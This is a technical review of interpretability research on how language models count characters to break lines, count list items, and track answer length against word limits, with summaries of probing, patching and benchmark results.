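The attribution graph of the aluminum prompt connects all these steps. At the newline after "chemical", a feature for lines of 40 to 60 characters is active, because the line that just ended has 47 characters. At "called", a feature for counts of 35 to 50 is active. These are the most important features on the key side and the query side, respectively, of the link that Gurnee and colleagues first noticed. The boundary head matches them, attends from "called" to the newline and activates a feature for the approaching end of the line.

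Meanwhile, other features use the atomic number 13 to predict "aluminum". This prediction and the boundary feature are the two largest inputs to a break predictor feature, which influences the output more than any other feature in the graph. This feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum", so the model breaks the line.

If the atomic number is 50, the count, the width and the boundary signal are the same up to this point. But the predicted word is " tin", which fits, so the break predictor stays inactive and the line continues.

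The newline also gives the model information about the next word. The aluminum line stops eight characters short of the limit, so the next word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fit. This rules out "tin" but not "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that are active at newlines and respond to how many characters were left when the line ended. In the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40, the first line ends six characters short of the limit, and the next word, "fathers", has seven letters.

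These features are of little use for deciding where to break a line, but they could help the model choose the first word of the next one. The researchers didn't test whether it uses them for this.

### Words of several tokens

The plane compares the characters remaining with the length of the next token, but the whole word has to fit on the line. Suppose a model splits "photosynthesis" into " photo" and "synthesis". With eight characters left, the first token fits but the whole word does not, so a model that checked only the next token would start a word it couldn't finish on that line.

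Punctuation causes the same problem. If the full stop after "aluminum" is a separate token and exactly nine characters remain, the word fits but the full stop does not, so the line should break before the word. The replacement experiment could test this by setting r to 9. A newline would suggest that the model accounts for the full stop.

Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines well in ordinary prose, so it presumably has some way of handling longer words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the decision must involve more than the plane and that they couldn't see how the model handles output of several tokens. They did notice that break predictor features sometimes activate on tokens that take up no space, such as a marker that capitalises the following word. The marker has to stay next to its word, so the line must break before the marker if the word is too long to fit. In this case at least, the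 decision seems to depend on more than the length of the next token.

### Several likely next words

Unlike the aluminum prompt, most text has no single obvious continuation. Suppose eight characters remain on the line, and the model assigns a probability of 40 per cent to a four-character word and 20 per cent to each of three ten-character words. The four-character word is the most likely and would fit, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the next word is too long, so a newline is the better prediction.

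Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to break lines by simply moving the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the newline. If it did, the words that fit would keep the probabilities they have in the same text without newlines, and the newline would take the rest. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the text without newlines, and the two sets were quite different.

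The comparison doesn't rule out a rougher version. Removing the newlines also removes the signs that the text has a fixed width, which could change the predictions for other reasons. The features that make all long tokens less likely have a partly similar effect. Testing prompts with several plausible words of different lengths would show whether the model breaks the line when most of the probability is on long words, or only when the most likely word is too long.

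If the model's estimate of the characters remaining could be off by two or three, the model should still give a newline some probability when the next word seems to fit with one character to spare. The researchers also left open how the model allows for such errors.

### Documents with more than one width

All the test texts had a constant width, but real documents often change width, such as at an indented quotation. Suppose a text of width 70 is followed by a quotation wrapped at 50. If the model used the longest earlier line, it would expect lines of about 70 characters throughout the quotation. If it used the moving average from the table above, its estimate would fall to 60 after one line of the quotation, 55 after two and 52.5 after three. These figures ignore the usual shortfall.

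The way boundary heads work suggests a third possibility. Each newline might store only the length of its own line, and the head could compare the current count with several of these lengths at once, so the model would not need a single estimate of the width. After one short line, the head would respond near character 50 of the next line, and again near character 70 if that line continued. Texts that change width would help distinguish these explanations, which make different predictions about the first few lines after the change.

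Gurnee and colleagues also mention footnotes in LaTeX and links in Markdown, where some characters in the source don't appear in the finished text. Text wrapped in a proportional font is even harder, because the limit depends on the width of each letter as well as the number of letters.

### Evidence from other models

Researchers have traced the whole line-breaking mechanism only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies of open models by Sinii and Balagansky and by Todd and colleagues covered the character count, but not how a model compares it with the line width or decides to break the line. Others could start from the attribution graphs that Gurnee and colleagues have published of a line-breaking prompt for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* reports a similar alignment of position and target length in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on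 a different task, involving strings of equal length. This is the best evidence that boundary heads are not unique to one model.

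## Counting the items of a list

When a model writes "Here are five reasons", the list that follows should have five items. To get this right, the model has to hold the announced number N, keep a running item count i, and end the list when i = N. The number may come from the user's request or from the model's own opening sentence. In the second case, the model fixes the number before writing any of the reasons.

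The count matters most at the end of each item. If a list should have five reasons, the next token after the third should start another item, while the next token after the fifth should start a closing sentence or end the answer. If the model's count is one too low, the list will have a sixth reason.

Numbered lists make counting easier because the count is in the text. When an item begins with "4.", the model can look up the 4, add one to get the next label, and compare that label with the number of items requested. In a bulleted list every item begins with the same mark, so the model has to work out how many items it has written from the number of marks. The number of tokens written is a poor guide to the number of items, because one item may take ten tokens and the next a hundred.

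A model writing a numbered list of N items can usually get the next number from the previous one, but when to stop depends on N. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers into short programs. One of these transformers, with a single layer, does a similar task. It reads two numbers, such as 3 and 7, and writes 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and an end marker. One line of its program maps each number to the next and produces most of the behaviour, but that line can neither start nor end the sequence.

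An attention head could count bullets using a fixed reference point, as the character-counting heads do with the newline. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the introductory line and to each bullet. After i bullets, the introduction receives 1/(i + 1) of the attention, so the count can be calculated from that share. The share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 at the second bullet, but only from 1/31 to 1/32 at the thirty-first, so such a head would count accurately in a list of five items but poorly in a list of fifty.

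A model might also produce the right number of items without keeping a running count. It could choose five reasons at the start and stop after writing them all, or it could use a countdown mechanism like the one that *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* identifies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The finished list would look the same in each case.

### Lists that the model writes itself

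No published study seems to have traced a model's running count of items while it writes an announced list. The closest behavioural test uses much simpler lists. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked five models to write a letter or a word a given number of times, from 10 to 100, with requests such as "Write the letter A 10 times". In different versions of the instructions, they told the model to add numbers or other marks to keep track, gave no guidance, allowed it to count only "in your mind", or forbade counting.

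Even the open models did well when told they could write marks. Without that instruction, accuracy dropped and no model counted systematically on its own, although the GPT and Gemini models usually came close to the target. This is what one would expect if the models' internal count is only approximate and numbers in the text make up for the imprecision.

Hou and colleagues found that Llama's answers were too low when they asked how many items a sequence contained, but that it wrote too many items when asked for a given number. A single internal count that lags behind the true number would explain both errors. If the count included only four of every five items, the model would report 80 items in a sequence of 100 and write 125 when asked for 100.

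But repetition itself may be part of the cause, because a long run of one letter makes the same letter a very likely next token. Across all tasks, the smallest Llama model was off by more than 200 on average, although no target was above 100. An answer could be at most 100 too low, so some answers must have been far too high. A lagging count seems unlikely to explain errors that large.

Hou and colleagues also applied PCA to the last-layer states of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it wrote. The first component explained 17 per cent of the variance when the model wrote marks and 47 per cent when it had to count without them. A strong first component is weak evidence of a counter, because in a row of identical letters the item count rises with the token count.

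In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) made an early search for a running count, using keywords instead of list items. They asked open models for sentences containing up to five given words and labelled each token with the number of those words used so far. With the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", the labels for "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head" start at 0, rise to 1 at "sat", and reach 4 at "head". A linear probe on the last layer predicted these labels with a correlation of 0.845 to 0.898, depending on the model, and an average error of 0.53 to 0.68 keywords.

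That error is fairly large for a count that never exceeds five. The number of keywords used rises as the sentence goes on, so a probe that measured only progress through the sentence would also do reasonably well. Chen and Wan concluded that the models may be aware of how many keywords they have used, but they did not alter the count to see whether the sentence changed.

In another test, models had to write stories with a given word in a particular sentence, such as the second. GPT-4 put the word in the right sentence 72.4 per cent of the time, and in the right sentence or a neighbouring one 89.9 per cent of the time. For LLaMA2-13B, the best open model tested, the figures were 37.2 and 62.4 per cent. These models are old, but a rough running count of sentences would produce many near misses like theirs.

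Other early work looked at how a model ends a list whose length hasn't been stated. The blog post *mechanistic exploration of gemma 2 list generation* asked Gemma 2 for a short list, a long list or just a list of things such as vegetables or countries. According to a companion page, *Gemma2 Lists* (2024), the short lists had about 5 items, the long ones about 30 and the unspecified ones about 10. Near the end of the shorter lists, the model often wrote a blank space between the item and the line break, sometimes several items before the last. It therefore seemed to register that the end was near.

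The author used the blank to find features connected with ending the list, then switched off the five most influential features in each layer, one layer at a time. This lengthened the lists by less than one item on average at some layers and by 22 items at layer 0. However, the layer 0 features mostly represented the word "short" in the prompt. Removing them probably erased the request for a short list, which would lengthen the list even if the model's count of items was unaffected.

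### Items that the model has already read

Most counting studies test whether a model can report the number of items in a finished sequence. To do this, the model needs a count, which may be the same one it would use when writing, but it doesn't need to keep track of a target number or decide when to stop.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. They tested each model at one length after another and recorded whether its answer was exactly right. A model's counting capacity is the length that best separates a range of mostly right answers from a range of mostly wrong ones. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest models, while the amount of text models can read at once grew about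 80-fold.

Accuracy stays close to perfect up to the model's capacity and then collapses. It typically falls from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent over a stretch one tenth as long as the capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50. This drop is more abrupt than one would expect from the attention head in the illustration above, whose resolution declines gradually.

The wrong answers are also more regular than they would be if the model's running total drifted. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of 47 errors beyond the capacity were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct. The pattern persisted when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words, so the model doesn't lose the hundred when it writes the digits. Perhaps it represents the hundreds separately from the tens and ones, and can lose a hundred without changing the rest. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons in text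 before it answers, so the error could also occur during that reasoning.

Changing the separator can change how many items a model can count several-fold. One leading model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), which makes sense if the count depends on separators. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms*, Hasani (2026) used lists of one to nine fruit names, some with one kind of fruit and some with several, and put the question either before or after the list. Dai and Fan describe the result as an internal counter that updates with each item and uses separators as a shortcut.

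This suggests that when a model announces how many reasons it will give, it might count bullets and line breaks instead of the reasons themselves. The two counts usually agree, but they would differ if one reason had two paragraphs or several sub-bullets. Testing a model on such lists would be a simple way to find out which it counts.

### Where the count is, and where the model uses it

Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt could read the count at all four depths they examined. The probe was most accurate in early layers, where its rounded output was correct 69 to 96 per cent of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

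When a list exceeds a model's capacity, the early-layer reading still rises as items are added, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 times its former rate in five of the models and hardly at all in the sixth. The last-layer reading falls as the true count rises. The early layers therefore keep a weak signal of how many items there are, but this signal doesn't lead to a correct answer.

Changing the internal count at the last token, where the probe had read it, had almost no effect on the answer in any of the six models. Dai and Fan then changed it at every item in the sequence, from the middle layers onward. In three models, this moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for every item they added to the count, while random changes of the same size had little effect. For lists beyond the capacity, changing the count at every item moved the answer by at most 0.1 per added item. It had no effect in the other three models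 at any length.

In the three models that respond to the intervention, the count seems to build up across the items, and the middle layers then carry it to the last token. By the time the probe reads the count there, changing it no longer affects the output. The other three models may store the count in a different form, or spread it over directions that the intervention missed.

The clearest evidence for a running count comes from transplanting a model's internal states from one sequence into another. Suppose one sequence has 20 items and another has 30. Dai and Fan replace the internal states of the last eight to twelve items in the shorter sequence with those from the longer one, without changing the text. They then add more items, say five. A model that recounted everything would answer 25, whereas one that continued from the transplanted states would answer 35.

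| Model | Answers that continued exactly from the transplanted count |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 of 13 |
| gemma-4-26b | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 18 |

Transplants from a sequence with the same count changed nothing. A random change to the states would be unlikely to produce exactly the right total, so the states of the last dozen items must contain something close to a running total, at least in some cases. But most transplants failed in two of the three models, so earlier items or other parts of the network probably also contribute.

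The same procedure worked to some extent on a different kind of running state. Dai and Fan gave gemma-4-26b a history of objects changing places and transplanted the states for the last operation from another history. The locations the model reported moved towards those of the other history in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent after a sham transplant. The model still correctly reported which operation the text described. This supports the idea that the states hold a result as well as a copy of the text, although the sham transplant also had a large effect.

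When all the items are identical, the count is hard to separate from the length of the text, so Dai and Fan also used sequences in which the target item appeared among other items. The models represented the count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. But this task was much harder, and only 10 to 48 per cent of the answers were exactly right, even for counts well within a model's capacity for identical items. A list of five different reasons is well within these limits, but a list of fifty may not be.

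### A correct count and a wrong answer

A probe can often read the right number from a model that states the wrong one. A simplified version of the last step shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is

h = c·u + z

where c is the count, u is the direction that carries it, and z is everything else. The model gives each number word k a score w_k · h, where w_k is that word's output vector, and tends to state the word with the highest score. The count contributes c·(w_k · u) to the score. If u is perpendicular to all the output vectors, this contribution is zero for every word, and the count has no influence on the answer. A probe can still recover c perfectly because it uses its own vector.

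The model therefore needs another step to turn the position along u into a high score for one word. Experiments in open models fit this. When Dai and Fan transplanted the whole last-layer state from another prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer, even if they restored the part that the probe reads to its original value. Transplanting only that part never changed the answer. The directions that do carry the answer come to hold it late in the network, at nearly the same depth as when the model just copies a number from the prompt.

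Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, proposes a specific place where the count is lost. The prompts repeated "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. With commas between the words, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered correctly, but Llama-3.2-1B did not.

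In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the true count with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. The prompts differed only in how often they contained "apple", so a probe that measured prompt length would have predicted the count just as well.

Venkatesh applied the model's final readout to earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens, to see when the wrong number appeared. In layer 14 of 16, the leading number was 12 before the MLP and 8 after it. Removing this MLP changes the wrong answer, so it contributes to the error. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count, but the 12 it replaced was also wrong. The correct answer, 10, was among the top five candidates but not first. The MLP may be only one of several places where the conversion from count to number word goes wrong.

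If a late MLP were the general cause of counting failures, models should fail in similar ways and a repair should work in more than one of them. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on the same lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets. The table gives the results for lists of common words. The probe reads the true count from the last layer.

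| Model | Correct answers | Correct probe readings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | Weak preference for even numbers |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | Even number for an odd count |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 92.7% | Even number for an odd count |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 97.9% | Too low |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.5% | Even number for an odd count |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | Even number for an odd count |
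| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of 10 common words correctly every time, but lists of 11 only 5 per cent of the time. It recovered at 12 and favoured even numbers, which would not happen if its counting simply became less precise with length. Splitting words into tokens is also unlikely to be the cause, because random strings took about four times as many tokens as common words in the longest lists, yet every model counted them more accurately.

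Even when the models answered wrongly, the probe recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the number the model actually stated, and it was right 40 to 76 per cent of the time. The true count is therefore easier to read at this point than the wrong answer the model is about to give. As with the apples, longer lists make longer prompts, so some of the probe's success may come from length.

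Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 to repair the errors on odd counts corrected about 20 per cent of them in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25 per cent in the 14B model, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. It also broke answers that had been right. In one comparison on Qwen, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. The evidence that the failure occurs in the late layers is therefore fairly strong, but the explanation that a single block causes it doesn't carry over from one model to another.

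The preference for even numbers could come from how often each number appears in text, since lists of ten are more common than lists of eleven. The researchers found that Qwen already had a gap between even and odd counts before instruction training, and that this training widened it. For OLMo, however, the frequency of numbers in a sample of its training data didn't explain the wrong answers it gave most often.

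Writing an announced list doesn't require this last step, because the model has to choose between adding another item and ending the list, but doesn't have to state i. A model might therefore stop correctly after eleven items but say "ten" when shown them, or count a finished list without error but write one item too many. Researchers would have to compare the two abilities in the same model, on the same lists, to learn how closely they are related.

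### What changes when the model writes the items out

Reasoning in text before answering helps with some counting tasks but not others. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They attribute this to the items being identical. A note such as "that makes twenty so far" helps little if nothing in the text shows which item was the twentieth.

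Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtained very different results in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, using items that a model can name. They hid up to 20 short records, each giving a city's score, in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Across 12 pairs of models or settings, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100 per cent for three records to 30 per cent for ten and zero for twenty.

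When the model is about to answer without reasoning, certain attention heads attend to all the records at once. With reasoning, the model lists the records one by one and the heads attend mainly to the next record each time, so counting becomes a series of lookups. If each lookup fails with probability γ, the model counts N records correctly with a probability of about (1 − γ)^N. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, it would count ten records correctly 82 per cent of the time and twenty records 67 per cent of the time.

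The model's internal states for different counts are also easier to tell apart when it writes its own list than when it reads records in a passage. Shan and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's state at the end of each record and matched it to the nearest of ten average states, one for each running count. This gave the right count 46 per cent of the time for records in the passage and 98 per cent for records in the model's own list. They used only correct, fully numbered lists for this comparison, so the written numbers may account for much of the improvement.

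A causal experiment avoided that problem by using lists without numbers. After the model had written, for example, its third record, the researchers replaced its states for that record with those for the fourth. If the states guide the listing, the model should then skip the fourth record and write the fifth. Qwen3-8B skipped to the expected record in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers put the original states back in as a control, the models did so in 0 and 2 of 30 trials, respectively. After a successful skip, the models almost always continued from the new position.

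This is the closest evidence so far for a running state that guides a list as the model writes it. But the state need not contain a number. The transplanted states also contain the record, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. If the fourth record is about Seoul, the states may encode only that Seoul came last. The model could then find the next record by looking for what follows Seoul in the passage. The list also has no announced total, because the model stops when it runs out of records.

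A list whose length is announced at the start would allow a cleaner test. Suppose a model has written two of five bulleted reasons for cycling to work. A researcher could replace the model's internal states for the second reason with those for the fourth reason in a list about learning Latin. If the states carry a running count that the model uses, it should write one more reason and stop. If they carry only the content, the model might start writing about Latin but should still write five reasons. Replacing the states for the announced number halfway through the list would show whether the model compares its count with that number or follows a plan it made at the start.

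After a model lists the records, it takes the total from its list rather than from the original passage. When Shan and colleagues set the states for the records in the passage to zero, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 70 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B. Accuracy fell to 1 and 15 per cent, respectively, when they zeroed the states for the written reasoning. The models can therefore count items they wrote, at least when they have to state the total afterwards.

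Listing items can help a small transformer count them, even if the items aren't numbered. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch to copy out each target character before giving the total, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy on counts up to ten. Another, trained to give the total directly, levelled off at 21 per cent. They trained only one model of each kind, but the difference is large.

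A model can also count a long list in parts and add the subtotals. A model that counts reliably only to about 30 can count 50 items as two groups of 25, because each group is within its limit and both subtotals are in the text when it adds them. In tests, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B remained accurate up to 50 items with this method, but someone had to mark the groups for them. When they answered directly, their accuracy fell sharply beyond about 30 items. A model writing a long list whose length it has announced could use the same method, with ten headings of five ideas each instead of fifty bullets.

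### Items counted from the end

A model may give the length of a list and the position of each item correctly, yet fail to identify the item third from the end. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *The Position Curse* (2026) with lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. Qwen3.5-9B gave the length correctly every time. In lists of 20, it identified items by their position from the start 83.9 per cent of the time, and by their position from the end only 16.1 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

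The n-th item from the end of a list of L items is number L − n + 1 from the start, so the third from the end of 20 is number 18. In a smaller model of the same family, Qwen3.5-4B, wrong answers clustered on a few positions whatever n was, so its errors don't seem to come from doing this subtraction and missing by one or two. Larger models also make mistakes on this task. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27 per cent of the time.

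The order of reading probably contributes to the difficulty. A transformer of this kind computes each item's vector from the text up to that item, so the vector can include the distance from the start but not the distance from the end. After reading the question, the model has to combine L and n and use the result to find an item before the first token of its answer. Reasoning gives the model more steps, and it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on such position questions, forwards and backwards, from 63 to 94 per cent, but did little for the smallest models. Training a low-rank adapter on position questions also helped, which suggests that the models partly lack practice. On a test of Python code, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 17 to 71 per cent for code that counted from the end of a list.

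The number of remaining items is easier to track in an announced list, because the stated length N is already in the text when the model writes the first item. When the model writes the second of five reasons, its internal states could therefore encode that three remain, which isn't possible when it reads a list with no stated length. The Position Curse gives a reason not to assume that models subtract the current item's number i from N in this way. Even a model that tracks both numbers correctly still has to compare them at the end of every item.

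## How much has been written, and why long word limits are missed

A model asked for 500 words can stop in the right place only if it tracks how much it has written. The number of tokens since the start of the answer is the easiest of the quantities in this report to find in a model's activations, because a transformer can get it almost directly from the order of its input. But users usually set limits in words, and it is much less clear whether models also count words.

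### Position is available within a few layers

Most transformers receive explicit information about token order. Some add a vector for each position to the embeddings, while others adjust the attention scores based on the distance between tokens. The number of tokens written so far is the current position minus the length of the prompt.

Models can learn to track position even when they are given no positional information. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without it. The largest predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors. They then trained a small neural network to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the model's activations. The network did no better than chance at the first layer, but could predict position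 by the fourth. By the middle layers, its predictions were as accurate as those made from the activations of the model with position vectors. They were less precise for tokens further into the text.

This works because a language model reads in one direction. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a transformer without positional information could not take order into account if every token could attend to the whole text. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token has more to attend to than the third. Haviv and colleagues suspect that the model in effect estimates how many tokens come before the current one. In support of this, they found that a model that reads in both directions learned very little without positional information.

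They also shuffled the tokens before a given token, and the model's error on that token rose sharply. This shows that the model uses word order, but shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the count.

### Telling a count of words from a count of tokens

As with characters in a line, a probe for word count can score very well on a model that tracks only tokens. If the average word takes 1.3 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6, token position alone would predict the word count over a 100-word answer with an R² of about 0.99.

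To test whether a model tracks word count or only token position, a researcher could, for example, write two 130-token passages, one with 120 short, common words and the other with 70 long, rare ones. A probe trained on ordinary text would predict about 100 words at the end of both if it relied on token position, but 120 and 70 if the model counted words. Swapping the two passages' activations partway through an answer would then show whether the word count affects when the model stops.

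No published study of answer length seems to have run this test. The closest evidence is the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where attention heads correct for the length of each token. This counter shows that a transformer can learn to count in a unit other than tokens, though only over lines of up to 150 characters.

In ordinary prose, a model could estimate its word count fairly well by counting tokens and dividing by the usual number of tokens per word. With the numbers above, its estimate after 500 words would typically be wrong by about 10 words, or 2 per cent. Unusual vocabulary would increase the error, but working in tokens rather than words causes too little error to explain why many models miss by 30 per cent or more.

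### Units that follow the length of a summary

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of the length written so far in Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models as the models shortened single sentences. One prompt set no length, another stated how many tokens to delete, and a third, the "priming" prompt, also stated the length of the original and the number of tokens to keep. At every token of the summary, the researchers recorded the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP. They then trained a small neural network to use these outputs to predict how many tokens the model had generated.

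The attention outputs of the second layer gave the best predictions. In the main tests their R² was between 0.94 and 0.99 for every model and prompt except Phi-3.5-mini with the priming prompt, where it was 0.73. The attention outputs of the first layer were nearly as good, but adding the token embeddings to them reduced R² to at most 0.32. The large differences between the embeddings of different tokens probably hid the information from a small probe without removing it.

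The predictions were about as good when the prompt set no length, so the models track the number of tokens whether or not the task requires it, as one would expect of positional information. But position in the whole text would not have been enough, because the original sentences differed in length. The heads must also supply something like the distance from the start of the summary. This could come from the share of attention that goes to the prompt, which falls as the summary grows.

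Moon and colleagues then examined the 5,120 hidden units (individual numbers) in the second-layer attention output of Llama-2-13B-Chat. No single unit tracked the count precisely. The best one had an R² of 0.11 with no stated length and 0.38 with the priming prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, the best units reached about 0.4 with all three prompts, and they were mostly the same units as with the priming prompt. Stating the lengths in the prompt therefore seems to make a few units follow the count more closely.

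To test whether these units affect length, the researchers multiplied the units' values by a constant at every token of the summary. With the priming prompt, positive factors such as 10 made summaries shorter and negative ones made them longer. This is consistent with the units tracking how much has been written, since amplifying them would make the summary seem further along than it is. Changing the units only at the first token had little effect, so the model seems to use them throughout the summary. Changing the units least related to length also had little effect.

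In one example, the model's normal summary was "Armenian midfielder may miss match against Russia." A factor of 10 shortened it by one word, to "Armenian midfielder may miss Russia match." A factor of −10 produced a 19-word summary, copied almost exactly from the 22-word original. Human judges rated the summaries only slightly less informative with a factor of 10 than without it (3.63 versus 3.70 out of 5).

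The summary in this example might also be long because the model lost the instruction to shorten the sentence and so copied most of it. A more convincing test would set the units to the values they usually have at, say, the twentieth token and check whether the model stops as it normally would there. Positive factors didn't shorten summaries with the two less specific prompts. In models whose attention heads share keys and values, including Llama 3, scaling the units controlled length only after fine-tuning. But the units found in summaries also affected length in translation and story writing.

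### How far models miss a stated limit

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models on 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. Each task came with ten limits, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and asked for exactly, at most or at least that length. For exact requests, the benchmark computes the relative deviation

d = (length written − length requested) / length requested

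and gives a score of 100·e^(5d) to answers that are too short and 100·e^(−2d) to those that are too long. An answer 10 per cent too short scores 61, one 10 per cent too long scores 82, and one of half the requested length scores 8.

| Model | Average deviation, exact requests | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
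| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 37.3 | 97.6 | 71.0 |

The other 23 models, including GPT-4o and the two small models, all scored below 60 on exact requests. These scores are for models available in May 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

Scores were much higher for short limits than for long ones, which the averages do not show. o3-mini consistently scored above 80 for limits up to 128 words, but no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. Some models refused the longest requests or stopped early, and at 8,192 words this happened in more than 10 per cent of answers on average. In one analysis of reasoning text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it. This is practical for 16 words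 but not for 8,192, which may explain why reasoning helps mainly with short limits.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the end-of-text token, which a model produces to finish its answer. They changed only the number of words in the request and recorded the token's probability and its score before softmax. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both fell as the requested length increased, up to 2,048 words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed this pattern only in the probability, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly in the score. With very long limits, the trend often reversed in all four models. The requested length therefore affects how strongly the model favors stopping, but only over part of the range.

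Small errors in this probability matter more in long answers, because the model has more opportunities to stop. Suppose a model writes paragraphs of 100 words and has a 2 per cent chance of ending the answer after each one. It would get through the 5 paragraphs of a 500-word answer about 90 per cent of the time, but it would get through the 82 paragraphs of an 8,192-word answer only 19 per cent of the time. To meet the longer limit reliably, it would have to keep the chance of stopping close to zero for thousands of words and then raise it sharply.

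### Training a model to count its own words

*LARFT* attributes missed limits to a poor internal representation of length and tries to improve it by training. To see how length was represented before this training, it probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 LIFEBench prompts with limits of 128 to 512 words. At the first token of the answer, a linear probe could predict the eventual length only from about layer 10 of 28 onward, but at the last token it could read the length from layer 2. The last-token result could easily reflect a count of tokens, since *LARFT* has no control for token position. It is unlikely to reflect a plan made at the start, because no plan was readable in such early layers at the first token.

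The first-token result also has a simple explanation. The prompt states a limit, and answers to requests for 512 words are usually longer than answers to requests for 128, so a probe that read only the requested number would predict the actual length fairly well. Its predictions would improve after training, even if the model's internal states had not changed, because answers then come closer to the requested length. Using many prompts with the same limit would remove this problem. If a probe could still predict which of those answers would run long, it would be using information beyond the requested number.

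The training combines two tasks. In the reinforcement learning part, the model writes four answers to each prompt. An answer of L words to a request for c words earns the reward

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c)

For a 200-word request, answers of 150, 180, 210 and 260 words receive rewards of 0.75, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the counting part, the model takes its own finished answers as input and learns to state their word counts.

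Counting practice alone hardly changed how well models kept to length limits. The LIFEBench score went from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. But when reinforcement learning followed the counting practice, scores across four models averaged 3.9 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Doing both at the same time worked even better.

| Model | Original | Trained on examples | Reinforcement learning only | Reinforcement learning and counting |
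|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.04 | 26.93 | 54.10 | 66.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.84 | 30.05 | 70.94 | 80.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.93 | 29.01 | 64.02 | 69.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.93 | 42.64 | 67.39 | 77.52 |

These tests left out limits above 4,000 words, which is one reason the scores are not comparable with the original LIFEBench results.

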